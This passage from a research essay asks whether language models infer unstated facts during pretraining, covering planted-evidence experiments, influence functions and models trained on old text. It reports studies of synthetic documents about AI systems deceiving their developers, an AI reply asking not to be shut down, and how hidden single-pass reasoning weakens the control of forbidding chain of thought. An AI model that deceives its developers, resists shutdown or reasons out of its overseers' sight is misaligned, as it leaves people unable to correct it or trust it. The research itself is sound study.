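The researchers then asked the models how G would use the fourth operator. In the first version, the model predicted that G would use the true meaning and that a source that had been wrong about everything else would use the false one. In the second version, it tended to predict that G would use the false meaning, because the source that G most resembled was wrong about that operator. Both datasets contained the true meaning of every operator, but a model could extend truthfulness to a new case only when sources that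 were right about one thing were also right about others.

Probes recovered both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever source the equation named. The model apparently computed both answers and then chose one based on the source. If large models do the same, fine-tuning for truthfulness might only have to change this choice, which would explain why fine-tuning on a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions worked as well as fine-tuning on four fifths.

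Each equation in the arithmetic data came with its source, but a model trained on web text often has to infer the source. Because the researchers assigned the label "true" at random, the model could learn only which sources agreed with one another.

### Separating truth from consistency

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reduced the idea to a single hidden bit. Each of their training examples contains two claims, for instance about the capital of France and the nationality of Churchill. With probability ρ both claims are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has learned the facts can use the first claim to judge whether to expect the right answer in the second. If there are very many possible wrong answers, this saves an average of

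H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

per example. The saving is largest, 0.69 nats, when half the examples are true. When 99% are true it falls to about 0.056 nats, which is still twice the gain from one flip of the biased coin, and web text contains vastly more claims than flips of any one coin.

Small transformers trained on such data first memorised the facts and only later began to separate true examples from false ones. In a simplified version of the model, this happened because the stated answer partly cancelled the remembered one when the two agreed. The simplified model developed the same separation even when every training example was true, so that the separation did not reduce the loss. The loss alone therefore does not explain the structure, as with the maps that formed in the path-star experiments. But when the researchers let this model also learn which tokens to attend to,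 it did not attend to the first claim and could not handle false examples.

To show that false claims cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. However, such labels generally reflect how an article presents an event, so if an article accurately reported that a strike did not happen, the strike would also be labelled false. The clustering is therefore weak evidence that a writer who gets one thing wrong will get others wrong.

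In their toy data, the "truth" is the answer that appears most often for each subject. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed this difference in frequency by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. To measure a model's preference, he divided the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of the correct solution and every error his program could have generated. A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50%.

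When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59%, and smaller models showed no preference for the truth. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, no model preferred the truth, and the largest scored 49%. The more usual test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, had given 87% for random errors. That test exaggerates the preference because a model that spreads its probability over many possible errors gives each one a low probability. Krestnikov withdrew his earlier evidence that compression causes models to prefer the truth after finding that the same problem had produced it. There was a slight preference for the truth over one false rule, which affected only the first step of a calculation, so consistency is probably not the only factor.

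These results suggest a limit to the persona account. Conspiracy websites also make similar claims in a shared style, so a model can learn them as a group, just as it learns the encyclopedias. It can learn from pretraining that the two groups differ without learning which one is right.

### The character of an AI system

Web text also describes AI systems, in news, research papers and a lot of fiction. A model might draw on these descriptions when it later has to answer as an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by changing the descriptions and pretraining again. Each of their models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text.

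The researchers trained one model on ordinary data. For a second, they removed documents that mentioned AI, using a list of blocked terms that caught about 9% of the corpus. They trained two more on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens. One of these models saw synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, for example by deceiving their developers, and the other saw documents about AI systems that behaved well.

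The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and asked it two-option questions about such situations. They had generated about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind for each of 2,671 questions, and none for another 1,503. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices. The last column covers the 2,671 questions after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, with a prompt that told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

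| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra bad behaviour | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra good behaviour | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it survived post-training on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The documents about bad behaviour raised the rate only slightly, and after post-training the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to train away. The bad examples had a larger effect when the researchers added them only in a final billion tokens. The rate then rose to about 74%, and it was still 43% after post-training.

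The comparison between ordinary and filtered data bears most directly on normal pretraining, because nobody wrote the removed documents for the test, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect little preference either way. This model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. The researchers asked each question in both orders, which moves such a model's score towards 50%, so part of the gap between the two models may come from that tendency. The researchers could afford only one training run per condition.

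### Trait or imitation

The models may have learned a trait, such as a general tendency of AI systems to be honest, or they may have copied what thousands of documents said an AI does in each situation. Copying could explain the results on questions with matching documents. The questions without matching documents are better evidence for a trait, since the fall from 40% to 6% occurred in situations the researchers had written nothing about. But the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on the same kinds of risk, so the models did not have to generalise very far.

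Other tests suggest the effect was narrow. Standard personality measures such as agreeableness barely changed. The pretrained model with the good examples scored lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of these differences.

Tice and colleagues also tried teaching good character through fiction, which comes closer to requiring a model to infer a trait from conduct. They rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind AI companion, such as a cheerful and loyal one in *Huckleberry Finn*. The stories did much worse than the direct descriptions, although they contained more tokens than the descriptions used at the same stage. The researchers suggest that many of the words in a story describe plot and scenery, or that a model of this size can't infer honesty about a dangerous experiment from kindness on a river journey.

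The main result therefore looks more like the Pangolin experiment of Berglund and colleagues than like the experiment with unnamed cities. The model reasoned out of context when it recognised that a description of AI systems applied to itself, but the documents described the behaviour openly.

Post-training may also leave part of the assistant's character undecided. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises a proposal by Marks and colleagues that pretraining teaches a model many personas and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that an honest assistant and a deceptive one biding its time could behave identically in every training example, so the examples cannot show which of them the model has adopted. What the model learned about AI systems in pretraining might then determine which one it adopts.

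### Explaining a text by its source

Choosing the source that best explains a text is a form of abduction, or inference to the best explanation. In the language of probability,

P(source | text) ∝ P(text | source) × P(source),

so a model should favour a source that was likely to begin with and that would probably have written such a text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* tested whether models can do this when they know the possible sources only from training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots: the German-speaking Pangolin, Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The descriptions contained no sample replies.

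The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies matched the behavior of one of the chatbots, and asked the model its name. After one or more German replies, it called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when there were no earlier replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to name Axolotl. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, failed on all three. The replies appeared only in the prompt, so the model made the inference at answer time.

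In a second experiment, the researchers also trained on replies, fine-tuning GPT-4o over seven rounds on answers with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. A model first trained on the chatbot descriptions reached a share of 50% after four rounds, while one without that training needed all seven. After the second round, the first model called itself Axolotl steadily less often, even as it behaved more like Axolotl. It may have recognised Axolotl in the examples and used the rest of the description while forgetting the name, or the descriptions may have made the behaviour easier to learn without any such recognition.

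*Out-of-Context Abduction* also reinterprets the work of Krasheninnikov and colleagues as abduction. The hypothesis that a tag marks a reliable source explains why definitions with that tag agree with the answers. On this reading, their model did infer something that no document stated, but it was a single yes-or-no property of a string that appeared in a large share of the training documents.

### From sources to particular facts

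Web text offers similar conditions for learning about common kinds of source. An encyclopedia's style recurs across millions of pages, and each new page tests what the model has learned about encyclopedias. Pretraining therefore probably teaches models which kinds of source tend to agree and what to expect from them, even where no document contains that information.

The broken lift example differs from these experiments in more than frequency. Deciding whether a source is reliable takes at most 0.69 nats of information, because there are only two possibilities, whereas picking out one hotel and one fault took about 21 nats in the earlier example. The training text in the experiments also contained much of what the hotel reviews lack. Krasheninnikov and colleagues marked each source with a fixed string, Joshi and colleagues identified each source by name, and the most effective documents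 of Tice and colleagues described the behaviour directly.

Identifying who wrote a text could still help a model infer that the hotel's lift is broken. Thirty complaints about the stairs are good evidence of a fault if thirty guests wrote them, but not if a rival hotel did. A model that can tell these cases apart can weigh the complaints properly, but it still has to connect them with one another and with a lift that none of them mentions.

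## Testing for inference on a modern web corpus

If a model correctly answers that the hotel's lift was broken, a training document may have said so, the model may have inferred it when asked, or training may have already put the conclusion in the weights. Researchers can test each explanation, but some tests work only on models with public training data, which are not the strongest models, and others need a new pretraining run.

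### Searching for a statement

The developers of a few open models, such as OLMo, publish their training text. Researchers usually search it with an index that returns every document containing a given string. A search for "the lift was broken" would miss "the elevator never worked", a review in Dutch, and a table of repairs that lists the fault under a building number instead of the hotel's name. A search for the hotel's name and "lift" would also return reviews by guests who used the lift without trouble. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most widely used models because the developers do not disclose it.

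An exact search of the training data can also find no match for text that the model has in effect learned. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated an earlier experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model completed 74.4% of the test passages word for word, although none of them appeared verbatim in its training data. Presumably the data contained much of the same material in another form.

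Searching for the two names that a conclusion connects is safer than searching for a sentence that states it. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, did this for two-hop questions. One question asks for the national anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is based. The country, which the question doesn't name, is Cambodia, and the anthem is "Nokor Reach". A document that states this conclusion will normally contain the names of both the university and the anthem, however it is worded.

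Yang and colleagues therefore removed every question whose first and last items appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents from six public corpora. They searched for all the names that Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists for each item. This search reduced about 100,000 candidate questions to about 32,000. They also required each of the two separate facts to have at least one document that mentions both of its items.

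An older set of questions about celebrities shows why such a filter is needed. Yang and colleagues checked those questions against one public corpus and found that, for 85% of them, the first and last items appeared together somewhere. But the filter is crude. For questions about the rounded latitude of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100%, probably because a famous name and a two-digit number are bound to occur on the same page somewhere.

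They also removed questions that a model could answer without combining the two facts, such as where the University of Washington is, which it can guess from the name. They discarded a correct answer if the model gave the same answer when the question left out the first item, or if it wrote down the middle item before answering. The percentages below cover only the remaining questions for which the model knew both facts.

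| Middle item | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| University | 58 | too few to measure | too few to measure |
| City | 33 | too few to measure | too few to measure |
| All | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall figures mostly reflect questions about years, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a given person was born. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it scored 92.8% overall, so it had the facts and could combine them. The high figures for countries are based on few questions, but they changed little when Yang and colleagues repeated the search with Google, which covers about 400 billion documents. Across the five models with enough questions left, the rate fell by an average of 3% of its original value.

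Yang and colleagues suggest that models may do well with countries because pretraining text often combines facts about them, though they call this an untested hypothesis. Word statistics might also explain the models' success. The university and the anthem never appear together, but both appear with "Cambodia", just as "lift" and "elevator" both appeared with "stairs" in the earlier example. Training could therefore connect the two names directly, and removing documents that contain both would not prevent this.

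The filter could also miss a page in Khmer about the university, because it matches strings and Yang and colleagues collected their facts in English. They also cannot rule out that a developer trained a model on synthetic text generated from a database of facts, but they consider this unlikely because such training should have produced better scores.

OLMo 7B's training data could be checked in the order the model received it. For 110 questions, the model knew both separate facts at some point, did not seem to be guessing, and had never trained on a sequence containing both the first and last items. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point during pretraining, and in 12 cases it began to do so only after it had learned both facts. This is the best evidence here that ordinary pretraining can produce the ability without a stated answer, although 13 successes among hundreds of saved versions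 of a model are a small basis for any estimate.

Searching for pairs of names works well for two-hop questions because their conclusions often connect two unusual names. The conclusion about the hotel connects one unusual name with a common word, so the search would return too many documents to exclude. Researchers would have to read the reviews from that summer instead, which they could do only for an open model.

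### Chaining facts at answer time

Even a perfect search could not show when a model made an inference. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested newer models on combinations of facts so arbitrary that nobody is likely to have written them down. For example, he asked which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought.

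Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He could not switch off Gemini's reasoning and used a workaround, so there is a small chance that it wrote out hidden steps for some of its answers.

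Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 scored this high only with filler tokens, extra tokens that carry no information about the answer. Here the filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) finds that several kinds of filler improve accuracy across models and tasks, and that the benefit grows with the length of the filler, then levels off and declines.

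Combining stored facts explains these successes much better than recalling a stored conclusion does. If a model knows the age at death of 10,000 people and has eight ways to use a number, such as looking up an element or a prizewinner, it could reach 80,000 conclusions. Almost none of them would help predict any document, so training does not push the model to store them. The filler gives the model more computation before it answers, without adding any knowledge.

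Facts learned in pretraining also seem easier to combine than the invented facts that Balesni and colleagues added by fine-tuning.

Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) gave models over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks and estimated how long a human would take to do the tasks that a model has an even chance of completing without a chain of thought. The figure was just over three minutes for GPT-5.5, and it had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Ward, Gould and Woodruff note in their summary of the study, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that some questions test recall, so the figure does not measure reasoning alone.

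OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went well beyond this trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so those ten were too easy to measure its ability well. Astra also did much better than earlier models on tasks that need several steps in sequence, including chained look-ups. Informal trials with newly written questions suggest that it can sometimes chain four or five facts.

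This weakens the common control of forbidding a chain of thought. Treutlein and colleagues could argue that GPT-3.5 was unlikely to locate a city from remembered distances in a single forward pass. That argument is much less convincing for a model that, without writing anything, can do work that takes a person fifteen minutes. The control still prevents such a model from reasoning in writing, but the model may still make complex inferences when it answers.

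### Stored conclusions and fresh ones

Filler tokens offer an easy way to test whether a model looks up a conclusion or works it out. If the model worked out that the lift was broken only when asked, filler should help it more on this question than on simple questions about facts stated in the reviews. If the conclusion was already in the weights, filler should help about equally on both. A larger benefit would be suggestive at best, because filler may help more on harder questions for other reasons.

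Another test changes one of the premises. Yang and colleagues point out that editing an underlying fact will not change a combined fact that the model stores separately. Suppose researchers edit a model's weights so that it gives Tesla's age at death as 79. If the model now answers "gold" instead of "radon", it is working out the answer from the age. If it still answers "radon", it may have stored the conclusion, or the edit may not have reached the place where the model looks up the age during a longer question. The test is less practical for the hotel because the evidence is spread over thirty reviews.

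Researchers can also look for the middle item in the model's activations. Yang and colleagues took the activations of Mistral 7B, an open model, at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and inserted them into an unrelated prompt to see whether the model would produce the year. This worked more often for countries than for years, matching the pattern in the models' scores, which suggests that successful answers pass through the middle item. Replacing the activations for one country with those for another would be a stronger test, because the answer should change to match.

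In the hotel example, the most informative result would be a model that can state that the lift was broken but cannot reproduce the complaints. If the model no longer had the complaints, it could not be combining them when asked. This would resemble the steering vector that located Paris without preserving any of the separate distances. But a model that fails to repeat a review may still retain some information from it, and the result would be weak evidence of inference unless researchers also showed that no document stated the conclusion.

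### Estimating the influence of each document

Influence functions estimate how much each training document contributed to a model's answer. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights. The method estimates how a model would change if its training data included one more copy of a document, without training the model again.

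Let θ be the weights, N the number of training documents and L the loss on an extra document d. Training on d pushes the weights against the gradient ∇L(d). How far they move depends on the rest of the corpus. If a change would make the model worse on many other documents, the weights resist it. The Hessian H, a table of second derivatives of the average loss, measures this resistance, and dividing by it gives the approximate shift in the weights:

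Δθ ≈ −(1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(d).

Now let f be the log probability of the answer under study, such as "the lift was broken". Multiplying the shift by the gradient of f gives the change in the answer:

Δf ≈ −(1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(d).

An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the document would raise the log probability of the whole answer by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

These formulas assume that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss, which large language models do not satisfy. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with an approximation that keeps the calculation stable, and interpret the result as the effect of a small adjustment that keeps the model close to its current weights and outputs. They warn that the method probably misses larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. If a model suddenly began to infer a shared cause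 from separate complaints, influence functions might not show it.

Grosse and colleagues plotted the distribution of influence across training sequences for eight examples. In all eight, no sequence had an influence above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. The answers contained far more than one nat of information, so the researchers conclude that many documents contributed to each. We would expect this result if models learn from scattered evidence, but also if many documents state the same fact.

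Larger models drew on less obvious connections. For a reply in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down, the most influential training sequences for a model with 810 million weights merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top sequence came from a novel in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay. In a large model, a complaint about the stairs might therefore influence a sentence about a lift even if they share no words. However, influence fell to almost zero if the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the question.

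Small influences are hard to separate from noise. Suppose each of the thirty reviews raises the log probability of "the lift was broken" by 0.02. Together they add 0.6, which makes the answer 1.8 times as likely. Suppose also that each of ten million unrelated sequences shifts it up or down by 0.001 at random. Most of these shifts cancel out, but their sum will typically still be about

√10,000,000 × 0.001 ≈ 3.2,

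or five times the total from the reviews. Grosse and colleagues raise a similar concern about adding up influences in their own data and know of no good correction. Their lists of top sequences also contained many that looked irrelevant, and they could not tell whether these were errors.

Researchers can do better if they know in advance which documents to check. They could compare the thirty reviews with thirty similar reviews of other hotels. If individual influences vary by about 0.02 within each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

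0.02 × √(2/30) ≈ 0.005,

so a real difference of 0.02 would stand out clearly. In practice, a few extreme values could distort the averages. For three of the examples that Grosse and colleagues examined, the fitted distribution of large influences had an infinite standard deviation, so comparing ranks would be safer.

A clear difference would show that the reviews contributed to the answer, but not whether training had stored the conclusion or only the complaints, since the reviews would matter either way. The method is more useful for finding statements that a string search missed, because a paraphrase or translation that gives the answer should rank well above a complaint about the stairs. However, it takes a lot of compute, and Grosse and colleagues could scan only a fraction of the pretraining data.

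Bordt and Pawelczyk cite several methods from 2025 that also avoid retraining, including Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC. Retraining without the influential sentences, as in the grammar study *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, measures their effect directly, but each check requires another training run.

### Planting the evidence

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by inventing a fact and adding evidence for it to the corpus themselves. If they choose the fact at random, no document can state it by accident. They also know every document that bears on it and can vary their number. Researchers can also limit what a model could have read by training only on text from before a certain date or by removing a whole subject from the data, but planting evidence gives them the most control.

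The main obstacle to these tests is the cost of pretraining, which Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced by running ten experiments in a single training run. They trained a version of OLMo 2 with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, and the experiments changed 1.8% of those tokens. A matching OLMo model trained without the experiments was the baseline. The two models scored 55.2% and 55.5% on 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments did not affect, so the planted text did little general harm. Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion weights.

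In one experiment, researchers inserted texts about invented entities into a model's training data. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the relevant facts and adjusted how often they appeared in later batches. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about these entities correctly. Researchers could use a similar program to find how many clues a model needs before it infers a fact, instead of fixing the number in advance.

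Experiments that share a training run might affect each other. To check for this, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly continued training a partly trained model with the data for one experiment at a time, which made up about 1% of the training text, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant effects between experiments, though the check did not suit one of the ten. The same check did detect known connections between benchmarks. For instance, training on the answers to one science test raised the score on a harder version by 6.2 percentage points.

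None of the ten experiments planted clues to an unstated fact, but the method would allow it with little extra work.

### An invented city in 100 billion tokens

Treutlein and colleagues used 5,045 statements about each unnamed city. Suppose researchers plant the same number about Ostrevane, an invented city at a random point in central Bolivia. The statements give its distance and direction from known cities, but none names its country or any city within 2,000 kilometres. At an assumed 40 tokens each, the statements total 201,800 tokens, or about two per million in a run of 100 billion tokens. With batches of 2.1 million tokens, as in Bordt and Pawelczyk's run, a statement would appear about once every nine steps. The original fine-tuning had about six statements per step.

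Learning Ostrevane's location would still reduce the model's loss. Without the location, the model would have to spread its probability over about 200 possible distances, from zero to 20,000 kilometres in steps of 100. With it, the model would have to spread its probability over only about five, because each distance includes a random error. This saves log(200/5), or about 3.7 nats, per statement, and about 18,600 nats if all 5,045 statements give distances. Specifying the location to within 200 kilometres takes only about 9.5 nats, far less than the total saving. But that saving is only about a ten-millionth of the total loss on the corpus, at the earlier estimate of 1.6 nats per token, so it is unclear whether the model would learn the location in training.

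One city would not be enough, because a model might guess Bolivia by luck. The researchers could plant 20 cities at each of three doses, with 505, 5,045 or 50,450 statements per city. These correspond to about 0.2, 2 and 20 tokens per million. At each dose, the 20 cities would fall into three groups:

- ten with consistent distances to a hidden location;
- five with distances that the researchers have shuffled so that they fit no location;
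- five whose documents state the country outright and give no distances.

The shuffled cities would show how often a model guesses the right country just because it has seen the city's name and the style of the statements. The stated cities would show whether the amount of text per city is large enough to teach a model anything about a new city. No city should have both distances and a stated country, since that could teach the model to infer the country from the distances, which is the ability the experiment is meant to test. The text for all 60 cities would take up 44.8 million tokens, or 0.045% of the training run.

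The researchers should also train a baseline without the planted text and test the models on real cities. If a small model cannot place real cities mentioned about as often as Ostrevane, it cannot be expected to place Ostrevane. When Bordt and Pawelczyk planted grade-school maths problems in their corpus, only models with at least 546 million weights learned to solve such problems. Training models at their four sizes and at about seven billion weights would show whether inference improves with scale. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 625 hours on one chip running at 400 trillion operations a second.

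The test questions should become steadily less like the training statements:

1. Repeat a distance that appeared in training.
2. Estimate the distance to a known city that never appeared with Ostrevane.
3. Choose its country from five options, including its neighbours.
4. Say whether July is a winter month there, or what language people probably speak.

The model should answer each question without written steps, then with filler tokens, and then with a chain of thought. The researchers should also put some of the distances in the baseline model's prompt, as Treutlein and colleagues did, to see what it can infer from them. They can use the versions of the model saved throughout training to check whether the model learns the location gradually or all at once, and whether it forgets the distances afterwards.

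| Result for cities with hidden locations | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Right country without steps, but the model cannot repeat the distances | Training stored the location |
| Right country only with written steps, and the model can repeat the distances | Training stored the distances, and the model combines them when asked |
| Right country without steps, and the model can repeat the distances | Either, so researchers need the filler and editing tests |
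| Wrong country, also for cities with stated countries | The dose or the model is too small |
| Wrong country, but right for cities with stated countries | These clues did not lead to the inference at this dose and size |

Only the last row is a meaningful null result, and only if the model also knows where real cities are. Even then, the test could miss a weak ability. With ten cities and five options each, a model that guesses at random would get five or more right about 3% of the time, so five is a reasonable threshold for success. But a model with a true accuracy of 30% would reach that threshold only about 15% of the time. Adding cities would help more than asking further questions about the same ones, because a model that misplaces a city will get most questions about it wrong.

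A null result would also not extend to models hundreds of times larger, which can learn rarer facts. The result might also depend on the wording, since a list of distances is unlike most web text. A second version of the test could scatter the clues through travel articles, timetables and weather reports, and sometimes refer to Ostrevane without naming it.

A positive result at the middle dose would show that a model can infer a location from evidence that makes up two millionths of its training text. It would not show that a model can infer that a hotel's lift is broken from thirty reviews, since even the lowest dose has about 17 times as many statements. To test that, researchers would have to invent hundreds of hotels, choose at random whether the lift works in each, and plant a few dozen reviews of each hotel by different invented guests.

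## Models trained only on old text

Researchers can test inference on real facts, rather than inventing facts and planting evidence for them, by training a model only on text from before a certain date. That text cannot include later discoveries, but it may include some of the evidence for them. The cutoff creates a natural experiment, as it did for the word embeddings that recommended materials years before their discovery.

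Telling a current model to forget everything after a certain date does not have the same effect as training it only on older text. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. Hindsight can also account for most of a model's apparent insight. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an open model with 20 billion weights on five pairs of rival explanations, three from the history of science and two constructed as controls. The model had to pick the explanation in each pair that reinterpreted the evidence. One pair set quasicrystals against the ordinary twinned crystals that Linus Pauling proposed. The model was right 87% of the time when the names were shown, but only 48%, about chance, when the researchers disguised them. Relativity was an exception, because the model could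 still recognise it from one formula.

### Hassabis's question

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could rediscover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The proposal appears in 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. It leaves open what would count as success. There are at least three possibilities:

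- The model finds later events less surprising than equally plausible events that did not happen.
- The model derives a discovery when a prompt supplies the evidence.
- The weights already hold the conclusion, so the model gives it in answer to a plain question, with no evidence in the prompt.

A model would count as having inferred something during training only if the resulting knowledge were held in its weights. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), however, describes Hassabis's test as a derivation from supplied evidence. In its version, researchers remove general relativity from the training data, give the system earlier observations and some consistency requirements, and see whether it invents principles like Einstein's.

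General relativity is also an odd choice for a test of inference from scattered text, because so little text in 1911 depended on it. The clearest evidence was Mercury's orbit, which turns about 43 arcseconds per century further than Newton's theory predicts. Suppose a model without the new theory treats every whole number from 1 to 100 as equally likely. Knowing the theory would then reduce its loss by log 100, or about 4.6 nats, the first time the figure appeared in training. After that, the model could memorise the number. A theory of gravity takes more than 4.6 nats to describe, so the training loss provides almost no incentive to infer this one.

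Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, also argues that Einstein had too few observations to reach the theory by generalising from them. He could not have deduced its axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms, so he had to leap to a new explanation. Zahavy concludes that language models are structurally incapable of such a leap. This conclusion seems too strong to draw from one historical case. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called this real conceptual progress, although the system combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

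More data might not be enough either. 张 also describes a July 2026 experiment in which Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different incorrect law for each system instead of the single law that governed them all.

### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose this cutoff because works published before 1931 are in the public domain in the United States. They know of no larger model of this kind, but DeepSeek-V4 was trained on more than a hundred times as much text.

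For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained an identical model on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text, with the same amount of computation. The modern model did better on average on standard tests. Removing questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 cut the gap on tests of knowledge by about half. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. The researchers suspect that poor transcription of the old text and its different mix of subjects explain the remaining gap.

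*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, also suggests that talkie's ability is limited. When it had to write its own answers, talkie struggled even to fill gaps in passages, whereas recent reasoning models scored above 90% on such questions. However, talkie did better than GPT-4o at writing passages that could have appeared in a given historical setting.

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared. In September, Yakura and colleagues still listed talkie among the largest models of its kind, and the project's own post still described the larger model as a next step. So it is too early to say whether a model several times larger would infer more from the same old text.

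### Surprise at later events

Levine and colleagues measured how surprising talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise here is the loss on a description, converted to bits and divided by the description's length in bytes:

surprise = loss in nats / (log 2 × length in bytes).

It rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

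In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on several models, including their own TypewriterLM. This model has 7.24 billion weights and was trained for about 2.6 passes over 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the text came from books in Harvard's library. The researchers collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries and measured how improbable each model rated the descriptions.

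They also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year of each. Their strict standard required the right year and at least one correct detail not in the question. The table shows results for four models, using the post-trained versions of the first three. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 was trained on pre-1900 text, and TimeCapsuleLLM on London texts from 1800 to 1875.

| Model | Cutoff | Surprise before cutoff | Surprise after cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
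|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 1.32 | 1.87 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.23 | 1.62 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.54 | 2.19 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM had the smallest rise in surprisal in the table, but it recalled none of the events. Its surprisal was already so high for events from its own period that it rose less for later ones. A small rise therefore doesn't necessarily indicate foresight.

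Rising surprise does not reliably show where a model's training data ends, either. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840. The paper measures surprise at year-by-year histories of events before and after that date, relative to the surprise of modern models. This relative surprise rose by 9% even for a small GPT-2 model whose training data included the test text, and by 9% to 20% for three other models trained on older text. A model trained mostly on old writing may therefore find accounts of later years harder to predict even when its training data covers them.

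Much of the extra surprise probably comes from new names and vocabulary. In Luo and colleagues' test, talkie's surprise rose by 0.55 bits per byte after the cutoff, which adds an average of 55 bits to a 100-character description. One unfamiliar name could account for much of that. To test for foresight, researchers could pair each event with a similarly worded, equally plausible one that did not happen, and count how often the model gives the real event a higher probability. With 200 pairs, a model that guessed would get about 100 right, and chance would rarely produce 120.

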